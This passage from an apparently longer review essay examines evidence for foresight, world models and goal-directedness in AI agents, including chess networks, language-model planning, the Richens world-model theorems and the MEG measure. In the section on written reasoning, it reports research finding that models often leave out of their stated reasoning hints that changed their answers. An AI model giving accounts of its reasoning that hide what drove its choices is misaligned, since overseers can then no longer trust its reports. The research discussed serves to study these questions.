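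They also found that one of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, has a connection from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this connection's single number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could read the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

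This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but only along one line and in puzzles chosen to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network's activations also contain information about the player's third and fourth moves, although the signal for the fourth is weak. The player's fourth move is the seventh in the sequence when the opponent's replies are counted. The same attention head carries information back from these later moves, particularly in lines that end in checkmate.

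Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the second move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. This suggests that Leela compares several lines, which is closer to search. Even so, Cruz can't rule out that the network is matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning. The importance of a future move varied greatly with the arrangement of the squares involved, as it might if Leela had learned many specialised tricks for particular kinds of sequence.

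#### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Look-ahead can also occur without determining the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up choosing another. They collected 8,648 such puzzles using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. Nearly half end in checkmate.

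They then repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. The square of the player's second move again had an outsized influence, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The look-ahead was therefore working. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer.

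In 87% of the puzzles where Leela did not choose the correct move, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of these puzzles, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the switch to a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. To test this, they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it placed less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

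That figure may overstate how much a preference for safety explains. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles usually reward aggression, so making a player more aggressive is enough to help it solve more of them. Across that set, the changed network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

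The late layers still help overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, adding the last layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268. A preference for safety is probably sensible in most positions, though wrong in these.

An agent may therefore fail the outcome-change test even though it predicts the new outcome correctly. A corridor agent could represent the last cell as empty and still walk, because a late layer biases it towards stepping right. We also can't tell what an agent will do from a prediction found inside its network unless we know how strongly that prediction affects the choice compared with everything else that does.

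### How far ahead language models prepare

A language model writes one token at a time, so looking ahead would mean preparing for tokens it has yet to write. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) distinguish two ways information useful for later tokens could appear early. In "pre-caching", the network computes something now that helps only later, possibly making its prediction of the next token worse. With "breadcrumbs", what helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model that has recognised a text as a recipe can use this for the next word and every word after it.

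To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models in which errors on later tokens could not adjust the computations made at earlier ones. This training does not reward pre-caching, so any advantage an ordinary model has over such a model must come from pre-caching. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to reward it. On ordinary text, the breadcrumbs explanation fitted the results for small models better, though larger models pre-cached more.

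Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model prepares. They compressed the model's activations into short codes, then calculated how much information the code for all the activations before it starts writing gives about its state at each later token.

The answer depended on the task. When small models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting level after ten tokens. When models had to write a path between two points in a network of numbered nodes, it didn't fade in this way. For short paths, the early computation contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

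Each path puzzle had two correct answers and a decoy. For short paths, the model's early computation shared six to eight times as much information with the unchosen correct answer as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8. The early computation therefore contained some information about the alternative, as we would expect if the model considered more than one route.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured shared information, which they don't treat as a direct measure of planning. Breadcrumbs could produce some of the same pattern, and nobody edited the activations to see whether the path changed. The method also yields only averages over many prompts. The grammar result held for a model with 0.3 billion parameters, but that is still tiny compared with commercial systems, so the ten-token figure can't be used to estimate how far ahead commercial systems prepare.

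Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined and edited the activations of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations already represented candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

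The change affected the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, so the model was preparing for an ending several words away. This is the same kind of evidence as in Sokoban, where altering the represented future also changed the actions leading to it. But the poetry result covers a single line, where the rhyme makes the ending unusually important, so it does not show that a model starting a long report represents how the report will end.

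### Planning in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text can contain explicit predictions, comparisons and plans. The model reads the text as it writes, so later tokens can depend on earlier ones. A model that plans only a few words ahead within its network could therefore plan a project lasting weeks by writing the plan out. Asked about the corridor, it might write that the coin is worth 0.5 and the prize 1, that the walk is safe, and that it will therefore go right.

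If the written comparison determines the answer, the model has foresight, and we can read it. But the model might instead have decided to go right out of habit and then written a plausible justification. The editing test applies here too, and is much easier than with activations. We can replace "the prize is worth 1" with "the prize is gone" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the model still goes right without noticing and correcting the change, that sentence did not drive the choice.

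Even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out other influences. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at an answer, such as a remark by a supposed expert. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

A model could answer these questions without writing much down. Written steps matter more when a task needs more computation than the network can do before producing a single token. For example, a model probably can't schedule fifty deliveries without recording partial results, and changing one of those results should change the schedule. Its text is then likely to be a better record of how it arrived at the schedule, though it may still leave out why the model preferred one acceptable schedule to another.

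## When success at long tasks requires a model of the world

Researchers can reveal foresight by editing a network's activations or its written reasoning, but only one network at a time. If no agent could succeed at long tasks without a model of its world, we could infer from an agent's success alone that it has one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. It applies to any network design and any training method, because it depends only on what the agent can do.

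### Agents that take goals as inputs

The corridor agent has only one task, but Richens and colleagues study goal-conditioned policies, which receive a goal as an input and choose actions to suit it. A goal can be a condition, such as being in a certain state or taking a certain action, that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of sub-goals, or several alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer.

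Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The goal depth n is the largest number of consecutive sub-goals it can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve any goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this one succeeds at least 54% of the time.

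Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that the rules never change. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The corridor doesn't meet this last condition, because taking the coin or the prize ends the run. It will if we remove both and let the agent step left as well as right. To add uncertainty, suppose that the third cell is slippery, so that a step right from there reaches the fourth cell with probability P and otherwise leaves the agent in the third.

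A world model, in this setting, is an estimate of every such probability with a known limit on its error. Theorem 1 states that if an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1, its choices determine an estimate of each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Goal depth n | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
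|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.0047 |

If an agent can handle goals a hundred times deeper, the maximum error falls to about a tenth. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at depth 1,001 must contain fairly accurate information. Rare events are an exception. At depth 101, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may treat the event as impossible.

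### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose the agent starts in the first cell and has to step right from the slippery cell ten times, returning to it after each crossing. Its very first move settles which bet it makes:

- If it starts with a step left, it achieves the goal by crossing at most k times out of ten.
- If it starts with a step right, it achieves the goal by crossing more than k times.

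If P is 0.7, the chance of crossing at most 6 times is 0.35, so for k = 6 the agent should bet on more than 6. The chance of crossing at most 7 times is 0.62, so for k = 7 it should bet on 7 or fewer. An outsider who poses the goal for every k from 0 to 10 sees the agent switch bets at k = 7 and estimates P as 7/10.

An agent with δ = 0.1 switches at the same point. It may choose the worse bet only when that bet's chance is at least 90% of the better one's, which doesn't happen here for any k. The estimate is still rough, since the best agent would switch at 7 for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range but also make the goal deeper, because each attempt adds two sub-goals, stepping right from the slippery cell and then getting the required outcome. The opening move adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

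The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal for this to work, because the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of these either-or goals.

### Goals that concern only the next step

Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal for goals about the very next state, such as "be in the fourth cell after your next step". From the third cell, the agent should step right whether P is 0.1 or 0.9, because stepping left can't succeed. Its choice shows that right is better than left, but not how often a step right works. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough limit on any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices. Such an agent may still have a model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

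Theorem 2 is about short-sighted goals, not short-sighted training. Theorem 1 would still apply to an agent trained one step at a time with MONA if that agent succeeded at a wide range of deep goals.

The two theorems also improve on an earlier result, the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), which they summed up as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that any fixed rule from states to actions qualifies as a model under this theorem, even a rule that gives the same action in every state, such as always stepping right in the corridor. Nayebi (2026) similarly argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, where goals have depth 1, but fails when a task requires coordination over several steps.

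### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. The procedure used only the action each agent chose for each goal.

With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals with a depth setting of 10 to 0.031 at 200 or more. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the procedure can't extract better information than the agent has. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. An estimate based on 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03 when the true probability is 0.2, so most of the remaining 0.031 error was probably in the agents' own knowledge.

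Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ equaled 1 and the theorem's error limit guaranteed nothing. The procedure still extracted fairly accurate models because the agents did well on average.

However, the experiment can't show that agents trained without an explicit model develop one, because Richens and colleagues built agents that learned such a model and planned with it. The experiment tests only the procedure for extracting a model, so the claim that every broadly competent agent has one rests on the proof.

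### Brooks's robots and the need to commit early

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of the world. Brooks built insect-like robots with several layers of control running in parallel, each a fairly simple link from sensors to motors. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) quotes his conclusion: "It turns out to be better to use the world as its own model." A robot that turns whenever its sensors detect a wall doesn't need a map of the room, so an outdated map can't mislead it.

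This works when the agent can look before it has to choose. In the bet on the slippery floor, the agent must choose before its first attempt to cross. No sensor can show how the next ten attempts will go, so the agent must already have information about them.

If the agent could practise on the floor before betting, it would not need to know P in advance, but it would have to remember what happened. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out from experience which version of an environment they are in. They prove that if two versions require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish the versions in that state. The memory could be as simple as a note that the floor is "dry" or "slippery", which is much less than a model of the world. Yamin and colleagues also show that an outsider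 could reconstruct the effects of each action from the memory, but to do so they have to assume that it also contains enough information to predict the values of a range of extra goals.

Brooks's position can also be read in more than one way. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that he sometimes rejected only explicit representations and accepted that one process might pass a number to another, but the paper takes his slogan to mean that we don't need models at all. Theorem 1 counts against this stronger claim for agents that can achieve a wide range of deep goals. It is compatible with rejecting only explicit representations, because information about the world could be spread throughout the agent's wiring without forming anything like a map.

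The theorem also does not apply to a robot that only avoids obstacles, because it concerns broad abilities and obstacle avoidance is a narrow one. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) reports that Brooks's critics denied that following walls and avoiding obstacles had much to do with intelligence, but the theorem's scope does not depend on whether they were right.

### Goal depth is not length of time

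Goal depth counts sub-goals, not time steps. "Eventually reach the fifth cell" has a depth of 1, and so does "eventually reach the last cell" in a corridor of five million cells. An agent that is good only at distant goals like these falls outside both theorems, because Theorem 1 gives no useful limit at depth 1 and Theorem 2 covers only goals about the next step. The agent may know nothing about the corridor, since without a deadline, stepping left and right at random will eventually reach every cell with probability 1.

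Very deep goals can also require little skill. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that after the opening bet, an agent can achieve the goals in the proof as well as possible by moving at random. It will eventually have tried to step right from the slippery cell often enough, and it can't control whether it slips. A goal of depth 1,001 can therefore require an agent to know the odds of slipping so that it can bet on the outcome of 500 attempts, but not to steer towards that outcome.

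For the same reason, we can't convert METR's time horizon into a value of n. A programming job that takes a person 16 hours may contain many sub-goals, but METR doesn't test whether the model could achieve nearly every other sequence of sub-goals in the same environment. A long behavioural horizon doesn't imply that an agent has this range of abilities either. The original corridor agent gives up a coin for a prize four steps away, but we can learn from its policy only that it steps right.

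### Weaker assumptions and the limits they expose

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and sees the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes removes both assumptions when δ is below 0.5. An agent that chooses between the two bets by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 0.5 an agent's choices may contain no information. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

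The result for partly hidden environments holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in an environment where all states look the same would not need to know any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

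Nayebi assumes a limit on the agent's average failure across goals rather than on its failure at every goal, which is more realistic and fits what Richens and colleagues found in their experiment. When part of the environment is hidden, however, simple bets show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. Someone who bets on rain whenever the chance is above one half makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. To recover the probability, the outsider has to offer a choice between betting on rain and entering lotteries with known odds.

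Nayebi also stresses that success cannot require an agent to model distinctions that the tasks don't test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a similar theorem, which shows that an agent that performs well with a limited set of actions must model those actions but need not model the whole environment. A system that excels at long programming jobs may therefore have a detailed model of how programs behave but a poor model of how its users will react to them.

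### Containing a model and using it

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that a general agent's policy encodes a world model. They explicitly do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan its actions, though readers might conclude that from the conference version's title, *General agents need world models*.

The original corridor shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an outsider can read the values the agent has learned in the Q-learning table and knows the rewards and the discount factor of 0.9. Stepping right from the first cell has a value of 0.729. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.81, which is the value of the second cell only, so the step must lead there. The same calculation shows that the second cell leads to the third and the third to the fourth. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that this works in any finite environment without randomness, for almost every choice of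 rewards, even if the agent has only one goal.

The table therefore contains a complete model of the route, but containing a world model does not guarantee foresight. The agent only compares 0.729 with 0.5, and it still walks to the end of the corridor after we tell it that the prize is gone.

The same is true of an agent that passes the betting test. It could store eleven answers, one for each k from 0 to 10, and look up the right one. An outsider could work out from the list that P is about 0.7, although no entry is a probability or a prediction of a crossing.

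Storing an answer for every goal becomes impractical as the range of goals grows. The slippery corridor has five cells and two actions, which make ten combinations. A sub-goal can specify any set of these combinations and any of three timings, so there are 3,072 ways to write one sub-goal and about 9.4 million ways to write a sequence of two. Many of these are equivalent, but joining sequences with "or" multiplies the possibilities again. An agent that can handle nearly all of these goals almost certainly works out its answers from something more compact. The effects of each action in each cell would be enough, and only a few numbers are needed to describe them.

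Broad competence is therefore good evidence of foresight, but not proof. The evidence is strongest when the goals are new to the agent. A new goal changes which outcomes matter, much as the outcome-change test does, and the agent can't have stored the answer in advance. Theorem 1 doesn't distinguish between new goals and practised ones, so an agent that has rehearsed every bet in the proof meets the theorem's conditions as well as one that has seen none of the bets.

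Even an agent that succeeds at new goals isn't always planning, since a successor representation can be enough when only the goal changes. A test of planning therefore also has to change what the agent's actions do. For example, the maintenance robot might fetch an engineer for a difficult repair because it predicts that its own attempt would fail, or because engineers usually handled that kind of machine in its training. If we give the robot a new tool that makes the repair easy and explain what the tool does, it has a reason to change its choice only if it uses a prediction about the repair.

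## Goal-directedness and how it differs from a long horizon

A corridor agent may predict the prize correctly before it moves and still not be pursuing it. Whether the prize is its goal depends on what it means to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a definition that doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. In his view, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will capture an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance.

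On this view, goal-directedness comes in degrees. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) take this view to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They calculate it in three steps:

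1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.
2. Work out how an agent with this goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume that the agent is otherwise as random as possible. This is the "maximum entropy" in the name.
3. Find the level that best predicts the actual behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

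For a single decision, an agent with competence β takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). With β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score for the decision is the average value of

ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(probability under random choice)

at whichever β makes this average highest. When there are several decisions, their scores add up and a single β has to fit them all.

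MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or right, with equal probability. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts exactly that percentage. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19.

| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | MEG towards the cheese |
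|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes towards the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left scores zero because the position of the cheese doesn't affect where it goes. The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always gets it, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

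### Why the score does not measure the horizon

The corridor agent has only one real decision, so if it always steps right, its MEG towards reward is ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score would be the same if the prize were 4,000 steps away. An agent that always takes the coin also scores 0.69 towards a utility function that favours coins, so by this measure the short-sighted agent is as goal-directed as the patient one.

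A longer task can raise the score if it contains more decisions. With a trapdoor in each of the second, third and fourth cells, an agent that walks to the prize makes four correct choices and scores 4 × 0.69, or 2.77. A random agent would get all four right only one time in 16. The extra evidence comes from the number of choices, and the distance to the prize adds nothing by itself.

A high score also doesn't show how far away the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. In the corridor, the first step can lead to the prize only through the second cell, so the agent scores at least as high for reaching the second cell as for reaching the prize. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without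 waiting for the final outcome, but that evidence is consistent with both a goal one step away and a goal four steps away.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the optimal agent's MEG towards the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies succeed when the goal is easier to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. They then used an algorithm to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, and the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its path better.

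A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its own actions count as outcomes, because its goal could be to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. An agent may also score low because the observer left out the outcome it pursues.

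### Policies that suit many possible rewards

Xu and Rivera measure goal-directedness without starting from a particular goal. They take the ratio of the probability that optimising a randomly chosen reward produces a policy to the probability that picking a policy at random does. A ratio of 1 is neutral. To estimate the ratio, they train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a policy a 90% chance of coming from optimisation, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

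The corridor agent has the maximum MEG but only a neutral ratio, because if the coin and every step had random rewards between −1 and 1, walking would be the best choice half the time, and a randomly picked policy also walks half the time. The ratio is high only for policies with features that many different rewards would favour. Xu and Rivera looked for such features in 10,000 random environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more often than optimal ones.

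One version of the measure places rewards in only a few parts of the environment, so an agent following the best policy often has to travel a long way to reach them. Xu and Rivera expect such policies to be far-sighted. They also give what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies should score low. If only the next reward matters, many policies are equally good, so optimisation is unlikely to produce any particular one. This is at most a tendency, because in the corridor the agent that takes the coin gets the same neutral ratio as the agent that walks. And if a measure favours far-sighted policies by design, high scores on it can't be evidence that goal-directed agents tend to be far-sighted.

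In the random environments, the classifiers could not adequately separate policies trained on a few rewards from policies trained on many. A similar test on the language model LLaMA-2-7B worked better. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, scoring every token, ten random tokens or one random token in each text. A classifier that read the models' activations ranked them correctly even on a different set of problems. However, scoring fewer tokens makes feedback scarcer without making the reward more distant. The result shows that the amount of feedback a model received can be detected in its activations, but the model may be no more far-sighted than before.

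### Using the abilities one has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures based on how well a system achieves a goal mix up motivation with ability. Someone who builds a crooked shelf may have tried hard with little skill. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

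(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when this was its only task, then calculated how high a tower it could build with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's accuracy would allow 16.8 cm, and its actual towers average 15.9 cm, then its goal-directedness is (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.5.

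Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

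These models are now old, and the experiments left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. The scores also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal, such as giving the short answers its developers rewarded.

The three measures give quite different results for the corridor:

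| Measure | Agent that always walks to the prize | Agent that always takes the coin |
|---|---|---|
| MEG towards total reward | 0.69, the maximum | 0.69, or −0.69 with a sign |
| Xu and Rivera's ratio | 1, which is neutral | 1, which is neutral |
| Everitt and colleagues' score | 1, full use of its abilities | −1, worse than random |

The last row applies only if both agents can walk. A random agent earns 0.75 on average, halfway between the coin and the prize.

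### Goal or habit

None of these scores depends on how the agent chooses. The agent that reads "right" from a table gets the same results as one that simulates the corridor. Xu and Rivera found something similar in a game where a taxi has to deliver a passenger. Their classifiers rated policies that read their moves from tables of stored values about as goal-directed as policies that used tree search, although they had expected tree search to look more goal-directed. The classifiers also gave similar ratings to policies they had deliberately spoiled so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and Xu and Rivera call the results inconclusive. But we should expect a measure based on behaviour to rate the tables highly.

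Everitt and colleagues explain that research on animal learning uses a different definition, under which behaviour is goal-directed only if the agent selects its actions according to their outcomes. The corridor table fails the outcome-change test, so a psychologist would call its walk a habit, even though its MEG is as high as possible.

The two usages disagree because MEG measures behavior only in the situations the observer includes. Suppose we measure it again with the prize worth 1 in half the runs and gone in the other half, and we tell the agent before it moves if the prize is gone. The table always walks, so it makes the better choice in half the runs. Whatever level of competence we assume, we predict its choices no better than by guessing at random, so its score falls from 0.69 to 0, the same as that of the mouse that always goes left. The agent that simulates the corridor makes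 the better choice every time and still scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to situations where someone has intervened. They expect this might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only under familiar conditions. They also compare MEG with an earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if it adapts when the workings of its environment change. The corridor table is an agent under that definition if it gets more training after the change, but not if it has to act at once.

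Which usage is better depends on what we want to predict. As long as the corridor stays the same, "it is going for the prize" predicts the table's behavior very well. Once the prize is gone, "it always steps right" predicts that behavior better.

Everitt and colleagues' tests can't always distinguish persistence from getting stuck. The researchers treat the number of times a model measures a block as a sign of persistence, but a language model might also measure a block forty times because it is stuck repeating the same output.

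### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model pursues its goal or follows cues that usually go with success. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid one square at a time. It received the whole grid as text, so it never had to explore.

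Arghal and colleagues tested the model in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so it had to collect a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

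The model's perfect score with the door doesn't show why it fetched the key, because an agent that simply goes for keys would score the same. Removing the door separates the two explanations, much as making the food unattractive does for the rat. Without the door, the model left the key alone in 83% of runs, so it does more than follow a cue. The other 17% suggest that it sometimes picks up the key for another reason. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association.

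The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds, because less than 3% of the moves in that grid were non-optimal on average, and some random mistakes would also have led towards the key. In the grid with two routes, the one with the key was just as good a way to reach the goal, so preferring it doesn't conflict with pursuing the goal.

Another explanation involves no conflict. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have overlooked that there was no door, or picked up the key in case it turned out to be useful. It would then have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken view of how to reach it. Stating in the prompt that the grid has no doors would test this. If the model still picked up the key as often, the learned association would be the better explanation.

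Arghal and colleagues checked for mistaken views of this kind in their ordinary grids, which had no keys. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of the model's failures may therefore come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some wrong moves will be right on a faulty map just by chance. Changing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses this map to choose them.

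The experiment gives little evidence of a long horizon. After the model had reasoned in writing, a probe could read its next move from the activations 66% of the time. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves 7% of the time, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but still weak evidence of a plan. A model can thus reach a goal many steps away, with only occasional detours, even when a probe can read little beyond the next move or two from its activations at any one moment.

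### Horizon, foresight and goals in combination

A policy can have any combination of a long horizon, foresight and goal-directedness. In the table, "goal-directed" has Dennett's sense, and "horizon" means the behavioural horizon, on either the training or the decision-time reading.

| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Long horizon, foresight** | A chess engine that searches | A corridor simulator that draws its target by lot |
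| **Long horizon, no foresight** | The corridor table | A barely trained corridor policy |
| **Short horizon, foresight** | An agent that simulates one step and takes the coin | The same agent with its target drawn by lot |
| **Short horizon, no foresight** | A thermostat | A weather model |

The chess engine is the clearest case of goal-directedness. It compares lines of play before it moves, and we can predict its moves from the goal of winning, even in positions that have never occurred before. But it also relies partly on habit. If we changed the rules so that giving checkmate lost the game, the engine would avoid giving any checkmate its search found, but beyond its search depth it would still rely on stored values that it learned under the old rules.

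The corridor table belongs in the goal-directed column only because of the usage we chose. A psychologist would move it to the right.

The barely trained policy shows that a distant consequence can influence behaviour without making it goal-directed. Suppose a few practice runs have raised the probability of walking from 50% to 55%. The prize has influenced the policy's behaviour, so it falls within the policy's horizon, but the policy's MEG towards the prize is only 0.005. Classifying the policy as not goal-directed is a matter of degree, because an observer could still detect the slight preference over thousands of runs.

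The agents that draw lots are artificial, but they show how foresight can occur without a stable goal. Before each run, the simulator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to seek the highest reward or the lowest. It then predicts both outcomes and acts on the predictions. Over many runs it walks half the time, so its MEG towards reward is 0. Someone who sees each toss would disagree with this placement, because they could predict every move from the toss and the rewards. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully visible only to an observer who takes the instructions into account.

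The agent that simulates one step has a very close goal, but that goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. The agent would also stop choosing the coin if we told it the coin was worthless.

A thermostat set to 20 °C reacts only to the current temperature, yet the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C predicts very well when it will turn on the heating. The rule "heat when it is below 20 °C" predicts the same thing, so the goal may add nothing. MEG can't settle whether it does, because it compares a goal only with random behaviour. A 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues instead compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is just a device, and it would favour the device hypothesis for a rule this simple.

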